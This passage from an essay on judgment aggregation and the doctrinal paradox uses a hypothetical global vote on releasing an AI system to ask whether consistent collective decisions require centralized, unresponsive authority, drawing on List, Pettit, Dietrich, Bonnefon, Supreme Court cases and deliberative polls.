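| | Chance of end of work | Its value | Chance of better tools | Its value | Expected value of release |
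|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90% | 1 | 10% | −3 | 0.6 |
| Second half | 10% | −3 | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 50% | −1 | 50% | −1 | −1.0 |

Everybody wants the makers to release the system, but a group that averages both beliefs and values will refuse.

Combining the figures another way would not solve the problem in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. If such a group adopts every belief that its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another, it must take its beliefs from a dictator. Dietrich reports that Mongin proved a related result in 1995, that when people's beliefs differ, a group cannot both maximize expected value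 and respect every unanimous preference.

It is less clear that the group should respect such unanimous preferences. Mongin called a unanimous preference "spurious" if it rests on conflicting beliefs. In Dietrich's example, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is 85% sure that he will win. They agree only because at least one of them is badly overconfident. The two halves of the world likewise agree only because at least one half is badly overconfident. Whichever way the AI system turns out, half the people will get the outcome they dread, and they dread it more than the other half enjoy it. Refusing release may well be the better decision, though people would find it hard to accept from an institution that was supposed to carry out their wishes.

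Dietrich proves that a group can be fully rational if it has to respect unanimous preferences only when all its members have the same beliefs. If small changes in members' views must also never cause a sudden jump in the group's views, the group has to combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by geometric averaging. So a group can act as one rational agent without a dictator and without making yes-or-no judgments. It still has to overrule its members sometimes, and the problem with members who are certain remains.

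### Living with a contradiction

Humanity could also keep its yes-or-no answers and tolerate some inconsistency among them, as sensible people often do. A historian may believe every sentence in her long book and also believe, because she knows she is fallible, that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, but giving up any of them would seem unreasonable.

Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, propose replacing consistency with a weaker requirement that permits such cases. A set of judgments fails this requirement if another set would contain fewer errors in at least one possible case and no more errors in any other. The table applies this test to the vote on release.

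| Humanity's answers | Errors if both conditions hold | If only control | If only shared benefits | If neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view: yes to P and Q, no to R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes to all three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes to P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes to Q only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No to all three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority view is inconsistent, so it must contain an error. But it contains only one in each of the three situations that people consider possible. Every consistent set of answers would do better than the majority view in some situations and worse in others, so the majority view passes the test.

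Some contradictory views are harder to defend than others. Suppose humanity held that the makers should release the system and that its benefits would be shared, but that people could not control it. This view would contain one error if both conditions for release were met or if only the benefits condition was, two if neither was, and three if only the control condition was. The majority view, that both conditions are met but the makers should not release the system, never contains more errors than this and sometimes contains fewer, so humanity would have no reason to prefer the first view.

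Majority voting passes the test whenever each member's views are consistent and no vote is tied. Each member's judgment set then describes one way the facts could be. Any other set of answers disagrees with the members more, on average, than the majority's set does, so it must be less accurate in at least one of those possible situations. The weaker requirement therefore avoids the standard doctrinal paradox, but Briggs and colleagues also prove a new impossibility result showing that more complex versions of the paradox can still arise under it.

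A group that accepts contradictory judgments has to be careful about drawing conclusions from them. In the running example, the official approved release by reasoning from the majority views on control and shared benefits. Under the weaker requirement this was a mistake, because a conclusion drawn from answers that each seem true can still be false. She should have looked at the vote on release, where 66% said no. This approach would work if every decision had its own vote, but it would fail when officials had to answer a question nobody had voted on by reasoning from what humanity already believed.

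List and Pettit rejected this approach in 2002 because they thought a group that gave up either consistency or deductive closure would make judgments too irrational to act on. That is too strong for the vote on release, where a plain majority against release guides action well enough. The philosopher Gerald Gaus questioned their whole approach in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012). He called it "constructivist", partly because they emphasized the discursive dilemma as a main threat to group rationality and gave premise-based voting qualified support. He contrasted it with an "ecological" approach, which means judging practices by how well they work in their surroundings, whether or not anyone designed them to form a coherent system. For example, courts with several judges settled disputes for centuries before anyone named the doctrinal paradox.

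List and Pettit already concede part of this point in their 2002 paper. They write that groups sometimes only roughly approximate full rationality, and they accept incomplete judgments as a workable strategy, though one that often has drawbacks. They demand consistency only because groups have purposes to pursue. Easwaran and Stern limit the demand similarly in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They argue that separate people are under no general pressure to make their opinions fit together, even when doing so would help them collectively. The pressure arises when they share a value and can organize themselves to pursue it.

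A group that pursues a purpose needs consistency mainly in what it sets out to do. The political party that promised tax cuts, higher defence spending and no cuts elsewhere could hold all three opinions indefinitely, but in government it could not write a budget that carried them out. Likewise, the world's governments could collectively hold inconsistent opinions about why an AI system was dangerous and still keep it switched off. But if they ordered its makers to shut it down and also required their hospitals to run on it, the two orders could not both be carried out. Step 2 is therefore right about connected actions but too demanding about connected opinions. Humanity would have to overrule a majority only where its decisions could not all be carried out together, or where it had to infer a decision from conflicting opinions.

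## How often majorities contradict themselves

If humanity has to overrule a majority only when majority views conflict, how much responsiveness it gives up to stay consistent depends on how often those conflicts occur. The impossibility theorems show only that they can occur. A procedure that overruled the public once a century would be almost as responsive as plain majority voting, while one that did so every month would be closer to what step 4 of the centralization argument describes.

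### One time in four

In the simplest model, each person is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent views in the vote on release: yes to both P (control) and Q (shared benefits), yes to P only, yes to Q only, or no to both. In a large group, about half the people then accept P and about half accept Q, so each premise passes or fails narrowly, with even odds. Views on P and Q are unrelated, so both premises pass a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the people accept both, so R (release) always fails. The group therefore contradicts itself whenever both premises pass, or a quarter of the time.

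With three judges, the majority contradicts itself less often, because two of them may accept both premises and so form a majority for the conclusion too. It contradicts itself only when the judges hold the same three views as in the contract case, in any order. That happens in six of the 64 possible combinations of views, so the chance is about 9%.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) calculates how often groups contradict themselves when the four views are not equally likely. The first column below gives each person's chance of accepting both premises, only P, only Q, or neither. The other columns give the chance that the group contradicts itself.

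| Both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 people | 31 people | 201 people | 1,501 people | No limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 29% | 37% | 61% | 100% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 0% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 52% | 61% | 78% | 100% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 44% | 39% | 22% | 0% |

The well-known figure of 25% is very sensitive to small changes in expected support. In the second row, each premise has an expected 51% of the vote and the conclusion only 26%, so a large enough group is almost certain to contradict itself. In the third row, expected support for Q is 49%, so a large enough group will almost certainly reject Q and avoid the contradiction. List proves that, as the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 if each premise has more than half the expected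 vote and the conclusion has less than half. The probability approaches zero if expected support for either premise is below half or expected support for the conclusion is above half.

An assembly of about 200 states is small enough for chance to affect its votes. If eight billion people voted independently, chance would typically move a vote share by about 0.0006 percentage points, so it could decide only an almost perfect tie. Real people influence one another, and a scandal or a popular film might move hundreds of millions of votes at once. But that would be a change in what people think, and the model doesn't predict which changes are likely.

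For a world vote, it makes more sense to ask how many of the possible patterns of opinion lead to contradictory majorities. Suppose every way of dividing humanity among the four camps is equally likely. List also considers this assumption in the published version of his article, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). Let *a* be the share of people who accept both premises.

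1. For release to fail, *a* must be less than ½.
2. For both premises to pass, the camp that accepts only P and the camp that accepts only Q must each be larger than ½ − *a*.
3. Once each of these camps has its minimum, a share *a* of humanity is left over. It can go to either camp or to the people who accept neither premise, and the range of ways to divide it has an area of *a*²/2.
4. Adding this up for every *a* from 0 to ½ gives 1/48. The same sum for all possible divisions is 1/6, so the contradictory ones make up one in eight.

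We have no particular reason to think that all divisions are equally likely, so this isn't a forecast either. But it shows that contradictory patterns are neither very rare nor typical.

### Accuracy, overlap and the number of premises

List gets more definite results by assuming that people have some ability to judge the facts. If both premises are true, and each person has between a 50% and about a 71% chance of being right about each, a large group is almost certain to contradict itself, because most people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. Above 71%, which is the square root of one half, a majority accepts both and the contradiction disappears. It also disappears if either premise is false, because a majority then correctly rejects that premise.

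The more premises there are, the more accurate people must be to avoid a contradiction. With three true premises, they need to judge each one correctly about 79% of the time, and with ten, about 93% of the time. If a safety standard had ten conditions and a system met them all, a contradiction would therefore be very likely unless people were extremely good judges of AI systems. In this model, contradictions arise only when release would be the right decision.

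As List stresses, this result depends heavily on the assumption that a person's judgments on the premises are unrelated. In the vote on release, 74% accept P and 60% accept Q. The share who accept both could be between 34% and 60%, and the running example uses the lowest possible figure. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be 44%, and the majority judgments would still be inconsistent. But a fairly modest correlation between optimism about control and optimism about the benefits, above about 0.26, would remove the contradiction, because a majority would then accept both premises and support release.

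Researchers have found very few convincing examples of elections in which majority preferences run in a circle, but List argues that this should not reassure us about contradictions in majority judgments. If voters are even slightly more likely to put the best option first than any other, then as the electorate grows, cycles among three options disappear, but contradictions become certain when the premises are true.

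His only evidence from a real electorate is a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. Nobody voted on the package as a whole, so this was not a contradiction, but voters would presumably have rejected the package if asked.

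*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) uses a different model and gives a much more reassuring figure. In this model, experts each list the states of the world they consider possible, then revise their lists by averaging them with those of experts who hold similar views. An expert becomes inconsistent only if her revised list rules out every possible state. The chance of this is always below 2%, and it shrinks as the group or the number of issues grows.

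The difference comes mainly from how many states each person considers possible. The experts start with random lists, so a typical expert considers about half of all states possible, while each person in the vote on release considers only one possible. If these people voted on the states instead of the propositions, no state would get more than 40% of the vote, so a majority would reject each of the four. The low figure found by Wenmackers and colleagues may fit a panel of cautious experts, but it is a poor guide to a public with firm opinions.

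### Contradictions on the US Supreme Court

Courts are the best place to look for real cases because judges publish their reasons as well as their votes. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* draws on work by the political scientist Matthew Hitt, who found 146 discursive dilemmas in the US Supreme Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010. That is a little over two a year. The Court decided very roughly 80 to 150 cases in a typical year, so perhaps 2% of its decisions were dilemmas.

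This rate could understate or overstate how often majorities contradict themselves. Hitt searched only cases in which no opinion had majority support, so he may have missed some contradictions. But the Supreme Court mostly hears cases that have already divided other judges, so we should expect more contradictions there than in an ordinary court.

One of the best-known examples is the Tidewater case of 1949, about whether residents of the District of Columbia could use a federal law to sue people from the states in federal court. Five of the nine justices upheld the law, but they split into two groups that rejected each other's reasons, so a majority of the Court opposed each ground for the decision. District residents have been able to bring such suits ever since, though the Court never agreed on why.

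As far as legal scholars have recorded, everyone has always treated the outcome favored by most justices as the Court's decision in these cases, so in practice the Court uses the conclusion-based procedure. Difficulties arise later, when other judges need the Court's reasons to decide a new case. After Tidewater, some courts followed the justices' votes on the issues and others followed the outcome. Scholars generally report that dilemmas make confusing precedents, although *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* points out that the confusion may arise simply because the cases are harder.

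The study tests whether later judges treat the Court as having a mind of its own. It uses cases in which a majority agrees on a reason for the outcome but splits over the premises behind that reason. Later judges should give the reason and its premises equal weight if they credit the Court with one coherent line of thought, but should give the reason more weight if they only count the justices' votes.

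Only 16 cases fitted this description, and citation data were available for 14. The AI model GPT-5 classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. The majority's reason scored higher than the leading minority premise in nine cases, lower in three and the same in two. It scored higher than the rival premise in eleven cases and lower in two. The study concludes that the dilemma raises "questions of institutional design, not … social ontology", meaning that it is a problem of how to set up voting rules, not evidence that groups have minds.

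The evidence for this is fairly weak. The median difference in scores was about 0.03 in both comparisons, and the majority's reason scored higher than both premises in only half of the cases. American judges also learn to ask which reasons had five votes, so they might favor the majority's reason regardless of their views on group minds. The record is more useful for showing what happens to an institution that occasionally contradicts itself. The Supreme Court has kept deciding cases for decades, and its contradictions have mainly caused problems for people who had to draw further conclusions from its reasons.

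### Which procedure people prefer

*How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon, 2007) examines how people want to resolve contradictions if they occur. In the study, 1,092 people in France read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a job for someone young and trilingual. Four of the seven thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. The participants then said whether the administrators should vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

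When nobody wanted the job, 35% of people preferred to vote on the criteria, compared with 50% when many people wanted it. These figures rose to 42% and 52% when long experience in management, which rarely goes with youth, replaced the criterion about languages. Simplicity had the strongest influence, accounting for about 16% of the variation in people's preferences. The desirability of the job accounted for 1.5%, and the fit between the criteria for only 0.5%.

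Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed the same people two versions of a problem. In one experiment, 260 people decided whether an employee was "competent and motivated", and later whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". The pattern of yes and no votes was identical in both versions. The answer that follows from voting on each criterion was chosen by 61% in the first version but only 45% in the second. Another 244 people answered similar questions with "or" in place of "and", and their choices shifted by 13 points.

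Bonnefon describes these shifts as framing effects, but they look less erratic if we count how many people chose the answer that was better for the employee:

| Is the employee … | Chose the premise-based answer | Chose the answer better for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| competent and motivated? | 61% | 61% |
| incompetent and unmotivated? | 45% | 55% |
| competent or motivated? | 43% | 57% |
| incompetent or unmotivated? | 56% | 56% |

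Support for the premise-based answer varies by 18 points, while support for the kinder answer stays between 55% and 61%. Most people seem to have had a mild preference about the result and picked whichever procedure produced it. Bonnefon similarly suggests that people choose the procedure that best avoids the mistake they worry about most, though he leaves open whether they do so deliberately.

The participants had nothing at stake and no reason to vote strategically, yet the result still influenced their choice of procedure. This influence would probably be stronger in a vote on releasing an AI system, where people would care a great deal about the result. They also might not lean towards leniency, since leniency towards a company could endanger everyone else.

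The public might not accept a vote count it could not follow. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011), Bonnefon mentions that many people in his pilot studies could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly when asked. At that time, only two papers, both his, had directly tested how people respond to the paradox. He also cites experiments with mock juries, which are somewhat more favorable to voting on premises. Juries that discussed the facts before the verdict seemed to work more carefully, and even members who disagreed with the final decision were more satisfied with it.

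### Whether discussion brings opinions into line

Majority voting is always consistent when people's opinions line up along one dimension, and List and Pettit hoped that discussion might encourage this. The best evidence on whether it does comes from *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

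*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analyzed nine such polls covering 13 issues, from electricity in Texas to the British monarchy. Participants ranked three to five options. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be put in one order so that everyone likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. Coal, natural gas and wind power, for example, run from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Someone who prefers coal should rank wind last, while someone who prefers gas can rank either of the others last. When rankings are single-peaked, majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

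Before the discussions, the share of participants who fitted the best available order ranged from 24% to 83%. Afterwards it was 10 percentage points higher on average. The share changed most in New Haven, Connecticut, where it rose from 52% to 80% after 132 people discussed whether neighboring towns should share tax revenue. If anything, participants became slightly less likely to agree on a favorite option, so discussion mainly clarified what they disagreed about.

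Learning seems to have contributed to the rise in alignment. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100. Alignment rose by 15 points among those who knew the most at the end, compared with 5 points among the rest.

The results are much less encouraging for issues that people had already heard a lot about. On the three most prominent issues, the average change in alignment was roughly zero, and among the less informed participants alignment fell by 11 points. Alignment on these issues started at 75%, only somewhat above the 67% or so that random answers would produce, because with three options any given order fits four of the six possible rankings. If AI is now a prominent issue in the same way, a weekend of discussion might do little to align opinions about it.

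On all 13 issues, some option beat or tied with every other option in majority votes both before and after discussion, so discussion had little to correct. Even in the Texas polls where only a quarter of participants fitted a common order, no cycle prevented the majority from having a first choice. This supports the view that cycles are rare, but the polls by List and colleagues measured how people ranked options, not their yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. By List's argument, contradictions among such judgments could be common even where cycles are rare.

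### Public deliberations about AI

According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), deliberative polls often produce substantial net shifts in opinion and measurable gains in knowledge, and they can reduce polarization on complex policy questions, though not on issues that are mostly about identity. Several recent deliberative polls have been about AI.

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's rules for algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared their answers with those of control groups.
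- In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States considered how people should use AI agents and where these would be most valuable, as Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned a broader forum with more companies for 2026.
- An earlier forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, from the Stanford center that houses the lab.

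Companies helped organize the last two and had an obvious interest in the choice of questions. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, but in September 2026 it was still designing community assemblies.

None of this research measures whether the world's majorities contradict one another on connected questions about AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people, in many countries, about both a decision and the reasons for it, and publish how the answers combine. Separate totals for each question can rule out a contradiction only when few people reject the premises. If 20% of people reject one premise and 25% reject the other, at least 55% accept both, so a contradiction is impossible.

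## What centralized means, and what consistency requires

Step 4 of the centralization argument assumes that making humanity's decisions consistent requires a central authority that is largely unresponsive to what people think. But "centralized" and "unresponsive" can each mean several things, some much less alarming than others.

### Four kinds of centralization

The table lists four things people might mean by calling a procedure centralized. For each, it shows which condition of the impossibility theorems the procedure relaxes and how a group could stay consistent without being centralized in that sense.

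| What "centralized" might mean | Condition relaxed | How to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A few people decide | anonymity | premise-based voting, with everyone voting on every premise |
| Some questions have priority over others | independence | distance-based voting with equal weights |
| The group checks new decisions against a common record of old ones | independence, once the record limits new answers | distance-based voting on all the questions at once |
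| One body has the final word on everything | none | any voting rule that several bodies can apply to the same votes |

Distance-based voting can produce consistent decisions without any of the four forms of centralization in the table if the whole agenda is considered at once, so none of them is strictly necessary. In practice, some are much harder to avoid than others.

Rule by a few people is the kind of centralization most of us fear, but it does little to ensure consistency. Pauly and van Hees showed that a group that gives up anonymity but keeps systematicity can guarantee consistency only by making one member a dictator. A council of ten wise people who voted question by question could contradict itself just as the three judges did.

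Anonymity is also a limited safeguard. It guarantees equal votes only to people who have a vote, so a committee of seven can satisfy it while ignoring everyone else. Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence either. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, examined the International Accounting Standards Board, whose company accounting rules more than a hundred countries have adopted. They interviewed 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor.

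Two men, one of whom sat on the board himself, had picked all fourteen of its first members. A faction that wanted companies to value what they own and owe at current market prices came to dominate the discussions. Its members had forceful personalities and long experience of setting standards, and many had the advantage of arguing in their native language. Although the staff were supposed to draft proposals separately from the board, some board members influenced what it voted on by meeting privately with the drafters, giving them text to insert word for word, or helping to choose whom to hire.

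The same thing could easily happen to a world body that regulated AI, because it would also depend on a small technical staff to write its proposals. The demand for consistency doesn't create this danger, since a board that decided every question by simple majority and accepted contradictions among its decisions would be just as vulnerable.

Giving some questions priority over others centralizes power only if someone can choose the priorities to suit each case. Humanity could set the priorities in advance, or use the sizes of the majorities to determine which view to drop. List and Pettit wrote in 2012 that they had never meant premise-based voting to be the default.

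The theorems have no bearing on whether a single body has the final word on everything. Their conditions concern how the group's answers depend on its members' answers, not who counts the votes or carries out the result. A single world government could follow majority opinion on every question and constantly contradict itself, and a hundred separate offices could apply a shared rule to the same published totals and all reach the same consistent answers.

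List and Pettit mentioned in 2002 that a group could also authorize one person to decide how to proceed only when the majority's views contradict each other. This would restore consistency if that person chose sensibly, and it would leave the majority in charge the rest of the time. But it gives one person the most power when opinion is most divided, and other procedures make such a person unnecessary. Pettit's model of a state is polycentric, with several bodies that check one another and none that has the last word on everything.

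### Two ways of being unresponsive

In the vote on release, distance-based voting makes humanity deny that the benefits will be widely shared (Q), although 60% of people think they will be. The method is unresponsive in the sense that the group's answer to a question can differ from most members' answer.

A procedure is unresponsive in a much worse sense if nothing its members think affects the outcome. This would be true of a council that refused every AI system whatever people said, and of a dictatorship for everyone except the dictator.

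The theorems show only that a consistent group must sometimes be unresponsive in the milder sense, as when larger majorities on two other questions override a 60% majority on one. Step 4 is frightening because someone who hears that human control of AI would be "unresponsive to what people think" imagines the worse sense, in which officials ignore the public.

Some procedures fall between the two. If everyone has a veto, humanity's answer on control (P) stays "no" until the last doubter changes their mind. Such a rule formally takes everyone's views into account, but in practice almost no change of opinion would affect the result. So we need to ask both whether members can change the group's answers and how many of them would have to change their minds to do so. The distance-based procedure does well on the second question, because a shift of a few percentage points can change the group's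 answers when two majorities are similar in size.

List and Pettit describe the milder kind of unresponsiveness more exactly with the idea of *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. They argue that a rational group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments as a whole, but not question by question, which is called *holistic supervenience*. For example, we can't tell whether humanity accepts Q just from knowing that 60% of people accept it, because the answer also depends on what people think about P and R.

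To know what a group will decide, we have to know its procedure as well as its members' votes. With the same votes, humanity releases the system under premise-based voting and refuses to release it under distance-based voting. Two groups with identical members could therefore hold opposite views because they are organized differently. This is one reason List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own.

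List and Pettit also claim that we have little chance of working out what such a group is disposed to do by looking at its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this does not follow. A group may have to hold beliefs that few of its members share, and its belief about one thing may depend on what they think about another, but neither fact makes the group unpredictable. In the vote on release, for example, anyone who knows the three totals can work out what humanity will conclude. Their claim is more plausible for a large organization with unwritten procedures. People who want to stay in control therefore have a reason to prefer a simple public rule, which lets them see in advance which opinions they would have to change to get a different result.

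Members may also want the group to depart from their own opinion on a question when they care more about something else. In 1995 the accounting board's predecessor had three years to complete a set of core standards, or the international organization of stock market regulators would not endorse any of its work. According to Alexander and Morley, the predecessor copied much of an American standard on financial instruments almost verbatim and approved it with very little discussion of the technical content. Its members may have had strong views on that content, but they cared more about the survival of their organization.

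### A party that forgets what it promised

Of the four kinds of centralization, a common record is the hardest to do without, because groups rarely get to ask all their questions at once. Take the political party that votes on taxes in January, on defence in June and on other spending in September. Pettit gives an example of how three members might vote:

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
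|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a workable budget in mind. A would pay for defence by cutting other things, B would cut defence to pay for the other things, and C would raise taxes to pay for everything. But the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

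Nobody could see the problem from the September vote alone. B and C vote for higher spending for reasons that make sense to them, and neither has changed their mind since January. Somebody has to look up the party's earlier votes to find the contradiction.

Pettit built an argument on this point in 2007. An individual agent stays roughly consistent mostly because of how it is built. The robot that sets bottles upright doesn't need to review its beliefs, because its designers made sure that new camera readings replace old ones. A group that votes question by question has no such mechanism, and the impossibility theorems show that choosing a better question-by-question rule can't provide one. Group agents are, in Pettit's slogan, "made, not born", because their members have to keep track of what the group has committed itself to, notice when the commitments clash and do something about it.

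This *system-level feedback*, information about the state of the group as a whole, has to reach people who can act on it. Pettit points out that a group has no perception or memory of its own, though it can adopt what its members perceive or remember. The party can therefore remember January only if at least one member does.

Pettit's argument has less force when all the questions come up together. A distance-based rule then finds and removes the contradiction without anybody reflecting on what the group has come to believe. When the questions come up over months or years, the same rule requires the old vote totals and may require reopening old decisions. If the tax vote was the closest of the three, the party would have to break its January promise in September under this rule. Some decisions can't be reopened at all, such as the release of an AI system that millions of people have since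 copied.

Other ways of avoiding contradiction also assume that members don't change their minds between votes. A threshold of more than two thirds rules out three conflicting answers because at least one member would have to accept all three, which a consistent person wouldn't do at any one time. But if members changed their minds between January and September, each could vote for all three without holding contradictory views at any moment. Even a group that required unanimity could therefore contradict its earlier decisions. A group whose opinions line up along one dimension faces the same risk whenever the median member's opinion changes.

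Pettit argued in 2003 that no group could be taken seriously if it dropped the older promise whenever it noticed a contradiction. A party would become "a laughing-stock" unless its followers and voters knew that it would sometimes keep a promise that had become inconvenient. He therefore expected most groups to usually let past decisions settle new ones, though he allowed that they might occasionally revoke a decision or even live with an inconsistency.

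That is a good argument for keeping promises, but a weaker one for keeping opinions. Voters might reasonably despise a party that abandoned its tax pledge every year. They would have no such complaint about a scientific panel that said in January that people could control a new AI system and withdrew the statement in June after further tests. A world body would have to distinguish its commitments from its predictions and be much more willing to revise the predictions.

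### Where the feedback can come from

Anyone who can read the record of a group's commitments can notice that two of them conflict, so this feedback need not come from the group's leaders. The accounting board, for example, has a "conceptual framework" that defines its main terms and is meant to keep its many rules consistent. When the board proposed a new version of one standard, people it had consulted pointed out that the proposal defined a liability differently from the framework, and the board withdrew the proposal.

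When the board withdrew that definition, another of its published standards contained a very similar one. Alexander and Morley report that this inconsistency was still there when they wrote, and they attribute it to the ordinary difficulty of thinking through the implications of many pages of regulation. Outside critics had found one contradiction but had not got rid of the other, so dispersed feedback works, but not reliably. A central office might have done better, although the board was itself a central office and had missed both contradictions.

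Correcting a contradiction is harder to divide among independent agencies than finding one. Suppose two agencies independently notice that humanity's majority views on release (R) are inconsistent. One decides that the public must be wrong about the benefits and changes the answer on Q to "no". The other decides that the public's reasons should prevail and changes the answer on R to "yes". Either change alone would have resolved the inconsistency. With both changes, humanity's view is that it can control the system, that the benefits will not be widely shared and that the makers should release it anyway, which contradicts the standard everyone accepts.

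The agencies can avoid this by following the same rule for corrections. Under the distance-based procedure, both would change the answer on Q, and neither would need power over the other. They could also agree that the first decision binds both, as a court may follow an earlier decision by another court of the same rank, but the outcome would then depend on which agency acted first.

Asking the public to choose the correction doesn't always work. Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that people may be unable to agree on which of three conflicting answers to give up, because majority preferences among the possible changes can form a Condorcet cycle.

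Even with a shared rule, somebody has to judge whether two decisions conflict. A government can't determine by logic alone whether a promise to keep AI systems "under human control" is compatible with letting them run a power grid at night while the operators sleep. Two agencies that read the promise differently can apply the same rule to the same record and reach opposite conclusions. They would need a way to settle the disagreement, such as another vote, an arbitrator for that dispute or a court, but none of these needs final authority over everything else.

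So consistency over time requires a modest form of centralization. Every body that acts for the group needs access to the same record of commitments and a common way of resolving conflicts between those commitments. Keeping a copy of the record in every city would meet the first requirement. Anyone who can alter the record or keep others from reading it has power, which is a reason to have many copies.

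### Is anyone there besides the members?

Some philosophers think the discussion rests on a mistaken picture of groups. Flanagan accepts the theorems but concludes that groups are not fully rational. As he reconstructs the problem, the intentions that people attribute to groups cannot all be fully rational and also follow from the members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit preserve rationality by accepting that some group intentions don't follow by a rule, whereas Flanagan holds that they all do.

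His reason is that we have no other way to find out what a group intends. A prime minister's press officer can learn her intentions by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain. But a parliament has no private thoughts to share, so its press officer can only look at how the members voted and apply the rule that turns votes into decisions. Without such a rule, nobody could say what the parliament intended.

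Flanagan also appeals to how people treat group decisions. In the Tidewater case, a majority of justices rejected each of the grounds for the Supreme Court's decision. Justice Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but everybody agreed on what the Court had decided. Flanagan therefore proposes a minimal standard for groups. Their intentions must not form a cycle, as majority preferences do when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but they need not fit the group's beliefs.

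This would weaken step 2 of the centralization argument, and it agrees with the earlier finding that groups need consistency in their connected actions more than in their opinions. However, the choice Flanagan describes depends on a demanding idea of rationality. He grants that a rule such as premise-based voting can make a group's judgments consistent, but denies that this makes the group rational, because the group has not reflected on which judgment to give up. The officials in charge of an AI system need a set of instructions they can carry out, and a rule can provide that without the group's reflection. Flanagan's minimal standard would be inadequate, though, when the officials had to work out from humanity's reasons what to do in a case nobody had voted on.

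Alexander and Morley argue that the theorem's conditions do not describe how real groups deliberate and, apart from the demand for consistent and complete judgments, are not standards every group should meet. The accounting board's founders chose like-minded people, so it never had to cope with every possible combination of opinions. Companies rightly give extra weight to the finance director on questions of finance. Committee members trade concessions on one question for support on another. Alexander and Morley say that these practices can make a group behave as if it had a mind of its own, but that we can explain its behavior by looking closely at the members.

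List and Pettit could reply that they never needed real groups to satisfy the conditions. The theorem proves that no group satisfies all of them, so a board that violates some is no surprise. The criticism is stronger against their next step, from the claim that a group does not decide question by question to the claim that it is an agent we can't explain through its members. Alexander and Morley's evidence comes mainly from one board, but it is enough to show that a group can fail to decide question by question without being such an agent.

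Their point about hand-picked members also doesn't apply to humanity as a whole. A board can choose members whose opinions won't combine into inconsistent decisions, but nobody chooses the world's population, so a procedure for all of humanity would have to handle almost any combination of views. If people governed through a small assembly, its members could be selected, and whoever selected them could make the assembly consistent by choosing people who think alike.

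Moen would prefer to stop treating groups as agents in their own right, and he worries about what such talk conceals. List and Pettit require a group to have consistent attitudes, which Moen says could mean two things. The group might end up with attitudes that fit together, or it might control its own attitudes independently of its members. Moen argues that only the second would make the group an agent over and above its members. He doubts that groups achieve it, because members who vote strategically can steer the group to the result they want. Suppose a party officially denies that emissions cause global warming because two members misreported their views when they voted. To explain the denial, we have to look at those two members rather than ask what the party believes.

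Speaking of group agents is still useful in practice because it lets outsiders hold a group to its record. If a company promised in March not to release a system without further tests and released it untested in June, its customers would say that it broke its promise, even though different majorities of the board had made the two decisions. They would be right to expect the company to answer for that. List and Pettit value the idea partly because people can argue with a group agent and put pressure on it as they would with a person.

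The two ways of speaking can be compatible. The centralization argument requires only that humanity's decisions be consistent, so it does not matter here whether humanity would also have a mind independent of its members. If Moen is right, that is somewhat reassuring, because humans would still make the group's decisions, though perhaps only a few people would be involved. A world body could announce that "humanity has decided" to release an AI system, with a consistent set of reasons and an equal vote for every delegate, even though three delegates had really made the decision through informal contact with the drafting staff.

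## Divided government, single sovereigns and world order

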